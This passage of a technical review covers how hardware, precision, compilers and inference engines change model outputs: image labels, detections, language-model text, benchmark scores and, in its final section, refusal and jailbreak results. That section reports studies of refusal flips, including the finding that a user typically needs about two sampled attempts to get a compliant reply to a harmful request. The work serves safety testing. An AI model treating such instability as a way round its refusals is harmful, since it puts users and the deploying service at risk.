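The engines in those counts used FP16. The group also built engines in FP32, and these still disagreed with each other. ResNet-18 rebuilds on the AGX disagreed on 95 to 151 images, compared with 183 to 243 in FP16. On the NX, the three FP32 engines disagreed on 85 to 89 images, whereas two of the three FP16 engines had agreed completely.

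The audit traces the disagreements to noise in the builder's kernel timings. For one layer of ResNet-18, one kernel was timed as 11% slower than the best alternative in the first build and 0.2% faster in the second. Reusing the first build's kernel choices removed the disagreements.

One result in the 2021 paper looks wrong. The paper reports that compiling ResNet-18 reduced its error on clean images from 55.18% to about 36%, and suggests that lower precision had reduced overfitting. Rounding is very unlikely to correct almost a fifth of a model's answers. In the audit, the original and compiled versions of ResNet-18 had the same accuracy, 71.96%, so the gap in the 2021 paper probably came from something else, such as a difference in how the images were prepared. This doesn't undermine the comparisons between engines.

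The audit also covers AutoTVM and AutoScheduler, two open-source compilers. Three engines built from the same model with either compiler always gave the same labels, so the baseline flip rate was zero. A compiler with a flip rate of zero can still change the model that the engineers tested, and these engines were about 1.5 to 3 percentage points less accurate than the original models. ResNet-18, for example, fell from 71.96% to 70.46%.

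### Newer measurements, by number format

In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) measured the baseline more carefully but did not compare GPU models. Using 7,854 photographs, Rane compared every converted version of four image classifiers with the original PyTorch model, which ran in FP32 on a CPU. No labels changed when Rane reran the original, raised its batch size from 1 to 32, or moved it from the CPU to a GPU in strict FP32. Rane could therefore attribute any label changes in the converted versions to the conversion.

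| TensorRT 10.16 engine | Labels changed, out of 7,854 |
|---|---|
| FP32, with TF32 turned off | 0 for every model |
| FP32 with default settings, which allow TF32 | 1 to 9, depending on the model |
| FP16 | 10 to 26, depending on the model |

The first row seems to contradict the audit, in which FP32 rebuilds disagreed on roughly 0.2% to 0.6% of images for the models that flipped most. At those rates, Rane should have seen about 12 to 45 flips per model. The TensorRT versions were years apart, but the images probably explain much of the difference. Noise makes more of a classifier's decisions close, whereas half of Rane's categories are easy. A flip rate measured on clean test photographs could therefore be too low for a camera that works at night or in the rain.

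Flips are much more common in INT8, a format that stores each number as one of 256 integers. Before converting a model to INT8, engineers have to choose scales that set the step size between integers. They usually do this by calibration, which means running a few hundred sample images through the model and recording the range of values in each layer.

Converting ResNet-50 to INT8 with ONNX Runtime, Microsoft's inference engine, changed the predicted label for 4.07% of Rane's photographs. Accuracy fell by only 0.15 points because the conversion corrected 102 errors and introduced 114. The other hundred or so changes replaced one wrong label with another. When Rane repeated the conversion with a different set of 256 calibration images, the two INT8 versions disagreed on 3.44% of the photographs. A team that recalibrates its model while moving to a new GPU could easily attribute changes caused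 by the new calibration images to the GPU.

Where INT8 preserved accuracy, most flips again occurred when the original model's top two probabilities were close. In a typical example, the original model gave "golden retriever" a probability of 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" 0.12, and the converted model chose the spaniel. But on two networks designed for phones, the INT8 conversions damaged accuracy badly and flipped many confident answers too. A conversion therefore has to preserve accuracy for the margin between the top two probabilities to be a good guide to which answers will change.

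In *Is INT8 Portable?*, Shin (2026) ran ResNet-50 on 1,000 images on different devices, keeping the model file and its scales the same. In FP32, every pair of devices Shin compared gave the same label to all 1,000 images. In INT8, two devices agreed on all 1,000 if they used the same integer kernel, but on only 958 to 965 if they used different ones. The GPU of a Jetson AGX Orin, running a TensorRT engine, agreed with the CPU on the same board on 961.

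Integer addition gives the same total in any order, so the sums can't cause the disagreement. But kernels differ in how they rescale and round each total for the next layer. Earlier work on language models had made two kernels on one GPU agree by restricting the scales to powers of two. When Shin tried this on an Intel processor and a Raspberry Pi, agreement fell from 958 to 919 or 869, depending on how the scales were rounded.

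Shin calls the FP32 predictions "bit-identical", but the comparison supports only the claim that the top labels matched. Shin also tested only one unit of each device, and the agreement figures don't cover any pair of GPUs. The figures are good evidence that INT8 should have a separate transfer test, but they don't predict how often an A100 and an L40S would disagree.

### Detectors

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a score. Many detectors propose many overlapping boxes and then delete all but the highest-scoring box around each object. If two boxes have almost equal scores, a tiny numerical difference can decide which one is kept. *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025) describes a detector for which a CPU and a GPU produced nearly the same numbers but put the candidate boxes in a different order, and the final detections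 differed. Sorting the boxes by score and then by position restored agreement.

The recent detector studies mostly compare a desktop or laptop with a small board, so they are only indirect evidence about differences between two data-centre GPUs. In *PanoDent-KD*, Ashraf, Shah and Hassan (2026) moved a detector for dental X-rays from a desktop to a Jetson Orin Nano. They counted the correct, false and missed boxes for five kinds of finding, such as fillings and implants, in each of 2,000 X-rays, which gave 10,000 sets of counts. They then checked how many sets stayed identical when they changed one step of the deployment.

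| Change | Identical sets of counts |
|---|---|
| From one software routine to another on the desktop | 97.59% |
| From PyTorch on the desktop to PyTorch on the Orin | 98.69% |
| From PyTorch to a TensorRT FP16 engine on the Orin | 99.68% |

Compiling the model changed the fewest results. Switching between two software routines on the same desktop, one for validation and one for prediction, changed more results than moving to the Orin. Ashraf and colleagues had set a minimum of 99.5%, along with limits on other measures, and only compilation met them all. They therefore don't claim that the desktop results carry over to the device.

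In *CucumberVision at the Edge*, Kaur, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured cucumbers with a depth camera and replayed the same 50 captures on a laptop, a Jetson Orin Nano and a Raspberry Pi. They compared the detector's boxes by overlap, the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. In FP32, the Jetson's boxes matched the laptop's exactly. After they compiled the detector with TensorRT in FP16, the lowest overlap was still 0.946. The average error in a cucumber's length rose from 0.58 cm to 0.64 cm, but with only seven cucumbers, that change could be due to chance.

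The detector's outlines of each cucumber, or masks, were less stable than its boxes. The masks from the Raspberry Pi overlapped the laptop's by only 0.823 on average and 0.447 at worst. With these masks, the Pi and the Jetson both overestimated length by almost 0.6 cm on average, while the laptop did not. Testing only the boxes would have missed this error. Kaur and colleagues had written their own code to read the detector's output on the two boards, while the laptop ran the model in PyTorch, so a difference in that code, rather than the hardware, may be the main cause.

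Some teams now routinely measure accuracy again on each device. For example, *Towards Practical Precision Agriculture* (2026), a study of fruit detection, builds every TensorRT engine on the hardware that will run it and then re-evaluates its detection accuracy. This catches a broken engine, but it would miss changes in individual detections that cancel out in the overall accuracy.

### Inputs chosen to cause disagreement

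Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, but most aren't flip rates. Wang and colleagues compared medical models running on a single GPU with the same models split over two or four GPUs by other serving software. They did not compare different types of GPU.

For five image models, Wang and colleagues ran an automated search for a slightly altered version of each image that the single-GPU set-up would still get right and the multi-GPU set-up would get wrong. The search succeeded for 21% to 98% of images. ResNet-18 had the lowest rates, at 21% to 27%. Rates for BLIP-2, a model that answers questions about images, ranged from about 50% to 98% depending on the serving software. When they ran the most sensitive layers in higher precision, the search's average success rate fell from 56% to 21%,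 which suggests that rounding caused many of the disagreements.

These rates matter if somebody might tamper with the images. A hospital can't use them to estimate how many ordinary scans would get a different answer, because they come from a search for images on which the two set-ups disagree.

The study's only results for unmodified inputs come from text questions to one language model, HuatuoGPT2-7B. Its outputs on one GPU differed from those on two GPUs for 24.85%, 25.80% and 45.82% of questions in three collections. Wang and colleagues report no rerun on the original set-up, so we can't tell how many outputs would have changed anyway. They give no flip rate for unmodified medical images.

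### Gross failures

Sometimes the output on a second device is wrong. In *TensorRT engine produces distorted outputs on Jetson Orin NX*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user described compiling VGGT, a model that reconstructs 3D scenes from photographs, on two machines. The compiled engine matched the original model on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer with a newer GPU. On the Jetson Orin NX, the engine built and ran without an error message, but its output was visibly distorted.

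This is one user's report, and the two machines had different software as well as different GPUs. NVIDIA's staff reproduced the fault and saw the loss of accuracy in FP32 too on a related board, the AGX Orin. They later confirmed that upgrading to TensorRT 10.16 fixed it on the same kind of Orin. The software version was therefore at least part of the cause, and the fault may have affected only some GPUs. Either way, the user would not have found it by testing on the DGX Spark alone.

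An older thread, *Different FP16 inference behavior on four GPUs*, describes a detector compiled with TensorRT 8.2. It worked on all four GPUs in FP32. In FP16 it kept its accuracy on an RTX 3060 and an RTX 3080 Ti, but produced very poor bounding boxes on an RTX 2080 and a Jetson TX2 NX. NVIDIA's staff reproduced the problem but did not give a cause in the thread. The user had also added a custom component to the engine and used different CUDA versions on some devices, so the GPUs may not have caused the problem.

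Shin found an even larger failure on a Qualcomm chip for phones and cars. The model compiled and ran without an error, but the chip's software ignored the INT8 scales in the model file, and ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. With Qualcomm's conversion tool, accuracy recovered to 73.5%. Even a short accuracy test on the chip would have exposed this failure, whereas finding a flip rate of 0.6% requires comparing individual answers.

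## How far language-model outputs and benchmark scores move

Changing the GPU alters a language model's text far more often than it alters an image classifier's labels. Cooper and colleagues ran three models on an A100, an L40S and an H100, one GPU at a time, with the same software, BF16 precision and greedy decoding. The table gives the share of problems for which at least two GPUs produced different text.

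| Benchmark | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 67% | 71% | 89% |
| MATH500 (500 harder maths problems) | 80% | 84% | 93% |
| AIME 2024 (30 competition maths problems) | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 31% | 99% | 100% |

The texts usually separated early. Depending on the model and benchmark, the first different token came after 65 to 208 tokens on average.

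As a baseline for these rates, up to 25% of the pairs of texts differed when Cooper and colleagues repeated runs on the same GPU, because the requests fell into different batches. That figure isn't directly comparable with the table. A problem counts as changed in the table if any of nine comparisons differed (three pairs of GPUs, with three runs each), whereas each pair of reruns counts separately. Outputs from two particular GPUs, such as the pharmacy's A100 and L40S, would therefore differ less often than the table's rates.

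The baseline variation between repeated launches can also be much lower. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (2026) reports that repeated launches of Llama-3.1-8B in BF16 agreed on 385 of 388 items in one experiment and on all 11,900 in another. In the same paper, different versions of the A100 matched each other bit for bit, as they had for Cankaya, but an RTX A6000 did not match them.

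### Long answers and close decisions

Longer replies are more likely to change, as the formula 1 − (1 − p)^L showed. With a 1 in 10,000 chance for each token, the chance that a reply changes somewhere is:

100 tokens: 1 − 0.9999^100 ≈ 1%

10,000 tokens: 1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 63%

A customer's question about opening hours might need a reply of 100 tokens or fewer, but a reasoning model, which writes out its working before answering, can easily produce 10,000.

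For BF16 models on different GPU architectures, 1 changed token in 10,000 is probably too low an estimate. The margins that Cooper and colleagues measured imply that the top two tokens were closer than the typical cross-GPU shift of 0.063 nats in roughly 0.6% of token choices. About half of all shifts increase the leading token's advantage, so about 0.3% of tokens, or 1 in 300, would change. At that rate, 28% of 100-token replies and 96% of 1,000-token replies would change somewhere.

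Each token a reasoning model generates may also be more likely to change. Yuan and colleagues found that the two most probable tokens in these models often have nearly equal probabilities.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary before the text changes. They ran four models of 8 to 12 billion weights on an A100, an RTX A6000, an H200 and Huawei's Ascend 910. On each chip, they processed a test question in a batch with other questions 50 times and recorded how much the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens varied at each step. They stopped comparing once any of the texts diverged.

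Probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly moved, while those between about 0.2 and 0.8 moved noticeably. The raw scores varied by similar amounts in all cases, so the difference comes from converting scores into probabilities. With two candidate tokens, a small shift Δ in the gap between their scores changes a probability p by about

p(1 − p)Δ

A shift of 0.063 nats moves a probability of 50% by about 1.6 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only 0.06 points. Fu and colleagues suggest that engineers could use this difference to estimate a model's sensitivity from a single run, by counting the tokens that had a likely alternative.

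The amount of variation was almost the same on all four chips and across four sizes of one model family, from 270 million to 12 billion weights. These results are among the few that include a non-NVIDIA chip, but they compare each chip only with itself, so they don't show that tests on an A100 carry over to an Ascend 910.

Fu and colleagues also found that the variation grew with batch size, whereas Yuan and colleagues found that it usually shrank. Both results could be right, because Fu and colleagues changed the other questions in the batch, while Yuan and colleagues kept the batch size fixed within each comparison and changed the type and number of GPUs. The results therefore don't establish that either small or large batches are safer.

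### Scores across twelve set-ups

Cooper and colleagues don't report BF16 scores for each GPU, so we can't tell from their results whether the changed texts contained more wrong answers. Yuan and colleagues measured scores for two reasoning models and two ordinary ones, using greedy decoding on twelve set-ups covering every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). The table gives the standard deviation of the twelve scores, a measure of how far they typically lay from their average, in percentage points.

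| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (ordinary) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (ordinary) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

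On three sets of programming problems, the BF16 figures ranged from 0.40 to 2.31 points. FP32 made the scores almost constant but took about twice the memory and running time. Even with FP32, the reasoning models produced different texts for 24% and 30% of the hardest programming problems.

Reply length also varied. For each AIME problem, Yuan and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of reply length across the twelve set-ups, then averaged the results over the problems. In BF16, the average was about 9,200 tokens for the first reasoning model and 9,300 for the second, but only 211 and 119 for the ordinary models. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens, and the ordinary ones only 2,048. Some of the reasoning models' replies may have repeated the same text until they reached the limit.

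The paper's abstract describes these results as up to 9% variation in accuracy and a difference of 9,000 tokens. Both figures are standard deviations, so the gaps between the best and worst set-ups are larger. On the six A100 set-ups alone, the first reasoning model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 AIME problems. On four L40S GPUs, changing only the batch size gave three scores with a standard deviation of 13.47 points. With 30 problems, this means the best and worst scores were seven or eight problems apart.

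### What a small benchmark would do anyway

Each AIME problem is worth 3.33 points, so a few changed answers make a large difference. Suppose that changing the set-up simply makes the model attempt every problem afresh, with a 45% chance of solving each one. The standard deviation of its score on n problems would then be

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.45 × 0.55/30) ≈ 9.1 points

This is almost exactly the 9.15 points that Yuan and colleagues measured. Real problems differ in difficulty, so fresh attempts would vary somewhat less than the formula predicts, but the large swing on AIME is still mostly what one would expect from a 30-problem test when nearly every output changes. On MATH500, where the model scored about 87%, the same formula gives 1.5 points, and they measured 1.04.

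For the pharmacy's test, with 1,000 questions and a score of 94%, the formula gives 0.75 points, or between seven and eight questions. This is pessimistic for short factual answers, since many of them won't change.

The twelve set-ups mix three kinds of change, but the published figures are enough to estimate the effect of GPU type alone. For the first reasoning model on AIME in BF16, the standard deviation was 5.44 points among the six A100 set-ups, 11.81 among the six L40S set-ups and 9.15 among all twelve. The total variation is the variation within each GPU type plus a part that depends on d, the gap between the two types' average scores:

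11 × 9.15² = 5 × 5.44² + 5 × 11.81² + 3d²

This gives a gap of about 5 points, or one and a half problems, but doesn't show which GPU did better. The scores vary so much that two groups of six would often differ by this much by chance. The same calculation gives gaps of about one point or less for the other three models on AIME, and about half a point or less for all four models on MATH500. These scores therefore show no sign that either GPU makes the models better or worse.

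The paper's comparison of GPU types includes two A100 standard deviations that seem to contradict this: 9.59 points for Llama-3.1-8B on the easy programming problems and 6.65 for the first reasoning model on the hard ones. Both must be misprints, because the standard deviations across all twelve set-ups were only 1.00 and 1.19 points. The six A100 scores behind the second figure, which the paper also lists, have a standard deviation of 0.66.

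### Why the average can stay the same

In BF16, the first reasoning model's text differed between at least two of the twelve set-ups for 99.6% of the MATH500 problems. Yet its average score on the six A100 set-ups was almost the same in BF16 (86.7%) as in FP32 (86.8%).

Yuan and colleagues point out that many changed tokens don't affect the final answer. When answers do change, changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right tend to cancel out over a large test, provided that the rounding differences aren't biased in either direction.

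This holds only if the differences behave like random noise. A faulty kernel or an FP8 running total that drops small numbers could lower the score every time, and a larger test would only make the loss clearer.

Averaging several attempts at each problem reduces the noise. On the six A100 set-ups, the first reasoning model's AIME score in BF16 had a standard deviation of 5.44 points with one greedy attempt per problem. When Yuan and colleagues let the model choose its tokens partly at random, the standard deviation fell to 1.72 points with 16 attempts per problem and 0.37 with 64. With 64 attempts, the standard deviation was higher in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16, so most of the remaining variation probably came from the random sampling rather than from rounding.

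### Different engines on the same GPU

Engineers often change the inference engine when they move a model to production, and changing the engine can affect scores more than changing the GPU. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared five engines (vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama) against Hugging Face Transformers on a single H100. They used five models with 4 to 30 billion weights and four benchmarks covering maths, science, factual questions and programming. They kept the weights, prompts and FP16 format the same, used greedy decoding, and sent one request at a time.

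The gap between the best and worst engines depended heavily on the model and the benchmark. On GSM8K, it was 0.09 points for Qwen3 30B but 16.6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the reasoning model with the largest swing in Yuan and colleagues' tests. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the gap ranged from 3.5 to 8.6 points across the models.

Pape and colleagues also repeated the GSM8K test on an L40, which is closely related to the L40S. Their scores for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B allow a comparison between changing the engine and changing the GPU.

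| Engine | Score on the H100 | Score on the L40 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 78.47% | 78.01% |
| llama.cpp | 78.24% | 78.24% |
| LMDeploy | 73.54% | 73.31% |
| Ollama | 61.87% | 61.71% |
| SGLang | 78.24% | 78.92% |
| vLLM | 78.32% | 78.54% |

Changing the GPU moved each engine's score by at most 0.68 points, or nine of the 1,319 questions. Scores for a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, moved by less than one point. But these are averages, and Pape and colleagues don't report how many individual answers changed between the two GPUs. They also left out TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's software for running language models, because it conflicted with the other engines' software, so we can't tell from their results how much a rebuilt TensorRT engine would change.

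Most of the 16.6-point gap came from the engines' settings rather than rounding. By default, Ollama applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the scores of tokens already used. This is a bad setting for maths, where the working has to repeat numbers. Ollama also added an extra marker at the start of the prompt, although Pape and colleagues had supplied the complete prompt. Turning off the penalty raised Ollama's score by 11.67 points to 73.54%, the same as LMDeploy's. LMDeploy had added the extra marker too, and removing LMDeploy's marker raised its score by 4.70 points to 78.24%, level with llama.cpp and SGLang.

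Smaller differences remained after these corrections, and no single optimisation consistently raised or lowered scores. Several engines use prefix caching, which reuses earlier computations when two prompts begin the same way and can change the order of addition. Turning it off raised the same model's GPQA score by 3.54 points (seven questions) in Ollama but lowered it by 0.51 in llama.cpp. LMDeploy picked arbitrarily between tied tokens, and making it always choose the lower-numbered token reduced the GPQA score by 3.54 points.

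The difference in total scores also understates how often the engines disagreed. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 16.6 points lower on GSM8K with Ollama than with Transformers, but the two engines gave different answers to 27% of the questions.

If the pharmacy tests its model with Transformers on an A100 and serves it with TensorRT on an L40S, it can't tell whether a lower score comes from the engine or the GPU. Running the production engine on the A100 too would help separate the two effects. Even with identical engines, the prompts may differ. Llama 3.2's standard prompt template includes the current date, so Cooper and colleagues got different prompts when their tests ran past midnight. In some tests, this alone made results appear to differ between GPUs on up to 37.6% of problems, until they held the date constant.

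Papers often report scores without the information needed to check for such differences. Pape and colleagues examined papers from major conferences between 2023 and 2025 whose authors had run language models themselves. Of the 2,257 papers that provided no code, only 36% named the inference engine.

### Engines that disagree more on some GPUs

Two programs running the same model may agree closely on one GPU and poorly on another. Engineers have run into this problem in reinforcement learning, where a model writes answers, receives a score for each, and learns to favour the kinds that scored well. A fast inference engine such as vLLM usually generates the answers, and a separate training program then recalculates the probability of every token. Both programs use the same weights, so their probabilities should match, but in practice they differ, a problem called the training-inference mismatch.

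Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated it at ByteDance after several training runs of a 14-billion-weight model suddenly collapsed on a cluster of L20 GPUs. Lu (2025), in *LLM-RL Training Stability*, summarises their work and gives the size of the mismatch on three GPU models. The measure is the average, over the generated tokens, of

log(probability in the inference engine / probability in the training program)

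| GPU | Mismatch, in nats |
|---|---|
| H20 | 0.0005 to 0.001 |
| L20 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| A100 | 0.01 to 1 |

According to Lu, a training run that collapsed on L20s could become stable immediately when engineers resumed it from a saved copy on H20s.

Rounding alone probably can't explain the highest figures. If two tokens are equally probable, the typical cross-GPU shift of 0.063 nats produces a mismatch of only about 0.0005. The top of the A100's range is 2,000 times higher. Lu reports that turning off cascade attention, a vLLM feature that shares work between prompts with the same beginning, greatly reduced the mismatch on A100s, so at least part of the cause was software, even though the problem was worst on one GPU model.

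This means the pharmacy can't check two engines against each other on an A100 and assume they will agree equally well on an L40S. The A100 isn't necessarily less accurate in general, and the exact ranges are uncertain. Liu and colleagues have since revised their post and corrected some readings from its figures. The mismatch can also change during training, as Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Precision*, so two GPUs are comparable only if they run the same saved version of the model. Engineers can remove the mismatch by making both programs use matching kernels, as vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) describes for a server with eight H100s.

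## Whether refusals and other safety results change

Benchmark scores often stay about the same when the hardware changes, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right tend to cancel out. A stable score is less reassuring in a safety test. Suppose the pharmacy's model refuses 198 of 200 dangerous requests on both GPUs. The two requests it answers on the L40S may not be the two it answered on the A100, and one of them may be much more dangerous. The pharmacy needs to know whether the model refuses the same harmful requests in production as on the test stack.

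Rare flips are hard to find. If 0.16% of harmful requests flip, in either direction, a test of 200 requests will probably find none:

chance of no flips = 0.9984^200 ≈ 73%

Yet a chatbot that receives 10,000 harmful requests a month would flip on about 16 of them.

Most changes to the text of a reply don't turn a refusal into an answer. The first few words usually determine whether a model refuses, so a refusal is most likely to change when the model is almost equally likely to begin with a refusal or an answer. This is probably more common with ambiguous requests. For example, a customer who asks how many sleeping tablets are dangerous may want to avoid an overdose or to cause one.

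### Batch size and refusals

The most detailed evidence comes from *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), a workshop paper that combines four studies. Kadadekar varied the batch conditions, not the type of GPU.

In the first study, Kadadekar gave three models with 1 to 3 billion weights the same prompts alone and in batches of up to 32, using greedy decoding. The safety prompts were harmful instructions, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and questions about social groups that might bring out bias. The other prompts tested knowledge and reasoning. The safety label changed in 0.51% of cases, compared with 0.14% for the capability label, which records whether an answer is right.

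Scoring errors may explain most of why batching appeared to affect safety more than capability. Software labelled the responses, and it could label a refusal differently when only the wording had changed. Kadadekar read 63 of the changed cases and found that only 17 were genuine changes in behaviour. This implies an overall rate of about 0.16%, close to the 0.14% for capability. Only one person reviewed the cases, so the corrected rate is uncertain.

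The second study covered 15 models. Its detailed report, Banterhearts Research Lab's *Technical Report 141* (2026), gives the results for two groups of models.

| Models | Safety labels changed | Capability labels changed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 7 | 0.63% | 0.47% | 1.36 |
| 8 more, added to balance the types of safety training | 0.85% | 1.09% | 0.78 |
| All 15 | 0.75% | 0.80% | 0.94 |

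Safety results no longer changed more often than other results. Rates for individual models ranged from 0.00% for TinyLlama 1.1B to 2.39% for Phi-2, and the type of safety training didn't predict which models would be fragile. Some rates may be low because the model rarely refused anything. SmolLM2 1.7B, for example, refused only 25 times when it processed prompts one at a time, so it had few refusals that could change.

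The best predictor of the safety flip rate was output instability, the share of prompts for which the text changed at all. The correlation was 0.909, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Some correlation is inevitable, because a label can't change unless the text does. Output instability is still useful, because engineers can count changed texts without judging whether each reply is safe.

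The 15-model rates probably overstate how often refusals flipped. Software assigned all the labels, and if the share of false alarms was the same as in the first study, the real rate of changed safety results would be about 0.2% instead of 0.75%. Also, more than half of the 470 safety prompts in the first group's main test were about bias or truthfulness rather than harmful requests.

The studies also disagree on the direction of the flips. Across the 15 models, 159 flips went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. In the third study, which varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 flips were towards compliance. That study found no overall effect, but it could reliably detect only changes of at least 4.7 percentage points, far more than the rates discussed here. Kadadekar could also confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had shared a batch.

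For the fourth study, Kadadekar used an H100 to rerun 55 cases whose labels had changed in the first study. The labels changed again in 22 cases with standard vLLM but in none with batch-invariant kernels, which also left the text unchanged. This is good evidence that rounding caused those 22 label changes, though some may again have been rephrased refusals.

The 33 cases that didn't flip again also matter to the pharmacy. According to *Conclusive Report 138-143*, a summary of the same research programme, the first study ran on a laptop with an RTX 4080, so the rerun used a different GPU. The software may have changed too, so the GPU may not explain the difference. Either way, a list of fragile prompts from one stack is not a complete guide to another. Banterhearts Research Lab warns that the prompts that flip may change with the hardware, although it expects the overall rates to stay about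 the same.

Batch-invariant kernels remove only the effect of batch size, so the zero does not mean that an A100 and an L40S would agree.

### Random sampling changes more refusals

Many chatbots choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Temperature 0 is greedy decoding, while at temperature 1 the engine picks each token with the probability the model gives it.

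*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026; first posted December 2025) measured how much refusals change with temperature and random seed (the starting number for the random choices). Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every request 20 times, once for each combination of four temperatures and five seeds. Another language model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 replies.

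All of these runs used A100 GPUs and the same version of vLLM. The table compares the lowest and highest temperatures, with five replies to each request at each temperature. The last two columns show how often a reply's label differed from the most common label for that request.

| Model | Requests with mixed labels, temperature 0 | Requests with mixed labels, temperature 1 | Replies with an unusual label, temperature 0 | Replies with an unusual label, temperature 1 |
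|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 1.5% | 7.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 3.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 2.8% | 6.8% |

Unusual labels were about 1.7 to 5 times as common at temperature 1 as at temperature 0, so ordinary sampling changed more refusals than the stack's variation did.

The temperature 0 columns give a baseline flip rate, because the GPU type and software stayed the same. They imply that any two runs would disagree on roughly 2% to 3% of requests for Gemma and Llama and 4% to 6% for the Qwen models. If the pharmacy found a difference of that size between one A100 run and one L40S run, it would have no evidence that the L40S had changed anything.

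These rates are higher than most of Kadadekar's, partly because Larsen used a third label for partial help, which gave labels more opportunities to change. When Larsen counted partial help as refusal, the average share of requests whose 20 replies received mixed labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

The judge was inconsistent too. Qwen 2.5 gave identical replies in all five runs at temperature 0 for 154 requests, yet the judge gave mixed labels to nine of them. If the judge was equally inconsistent on the other requests, it could account for about 50 of Qwen 2.5's 81 flips. For Llama, the judge gave mixed labels to only one of 643 requests with identical replies.

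The scoring method can affect safety results far more than the stack does. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a test that repeated harmful requests unchanged. The model appeared to comply with 100% of them at least once when software looked only for refusal phrases, but with 50% when a language model judged the answers. A comparison of two GPUs therefore needs the same version of the same scorer for both.

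Flips were also concentrated in certain subjects. In Larsen's closer look at Llama, 89% of the requests for copyrighted text were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 replies shared a label. None of the self-harm requests were unstable, which is mildly encouraging for a pharmacy, but there were only 15 such requests.

If the production chatbot samples at a temperature above 0, a single refusal is weak evidence even on the A100. Larsen estimated that, for requests that drew at least one compliant reply, a user would typically need only two attempts to get a compliant reply. The pharmacy would have to compare how often the chatbot refuses the same request on each GPU over many attempts, because one reply from each could differ by chance.

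Greedy decoding doesn't completely remove variation between runs. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on comparing jailbreak results, describes an experiment on four A6000 GPUs in which some prompts succeeded on some of 49 greedy attempts and failed on the rest. The cause may be how the software split the model across the GPUs.

### Comparisons that changed the hardware

No published study appears to have run the same refusal, jailbreak, dangerous-capability or agent tests on two types of GPU while keeping the software the same. The closest large comparison, Roig's (2026) *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested whether models invent answers. It gave models long sets of documents and asked about people and things that didn't appear in them, so any specific answer was a fabrication.

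The table gives the share of these questions that drew a fabricated answer at temperature 0, on NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI300X.

| Model | H200 | MI300X |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.59% | 1.88% |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 5.70% | 3.37% |
| GLM 4.6 | 8.68% | 7.04% |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 14.93% | 13.00% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22.82% | 20.24% |
| Qwen3 235B, FP8 | 25.25% | 24.31% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.87% | 28.57% |

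Roig concludes that hardware makes no meaningful difference. The best support is that Qwen3 235B scored 24.01% on one H200 server and 21.63% on another, a gap almost as large as the one between the H200 and the MI300X.

The conclusion is plausible, but the table isn't enough to establish it. Six of the seven models fabricated less on the MI300X, but by chance alone, six or more would move in the same direction about one time in eight. GLM 4.5 Air's fabrication rate fell by about 40% while its overall accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, so an engineer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the drop. Roig also reports averages, so we can't tell how many individual answers changed.

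An eighth model, DeepSeek V3.1, fabricated 14.38% of the time on the MI300X and 6.35% on the H200. Roig suspects the software, because the H200 servers ran a version of vLLM about two months newer. The gap had sometimes been reversed in earlier, informal measurements, and it disappeared when the versions matched.

*What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) includes a smaller check on SmolLM2 1.7B. The model's accuracy and several measures of how often it declined to choose an answer agreed within 0.8 percentage points between an Apple computer and an H100. The software also differed, which suggests that averages can stay close across a large change in hardware and software, but the check covers only one small model.

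In the blog post *AI inference provider performance inconsistencies*, ndurner reports a much larger gap from their own security tests of gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Results sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more between an RTX 5090 running Hugging Face Transformers and an H100 running vLLM. The hardware and the inference engine changed together, so the gap can't be attributed to the GPU. ndurner also doesn't say which set-up was safer.

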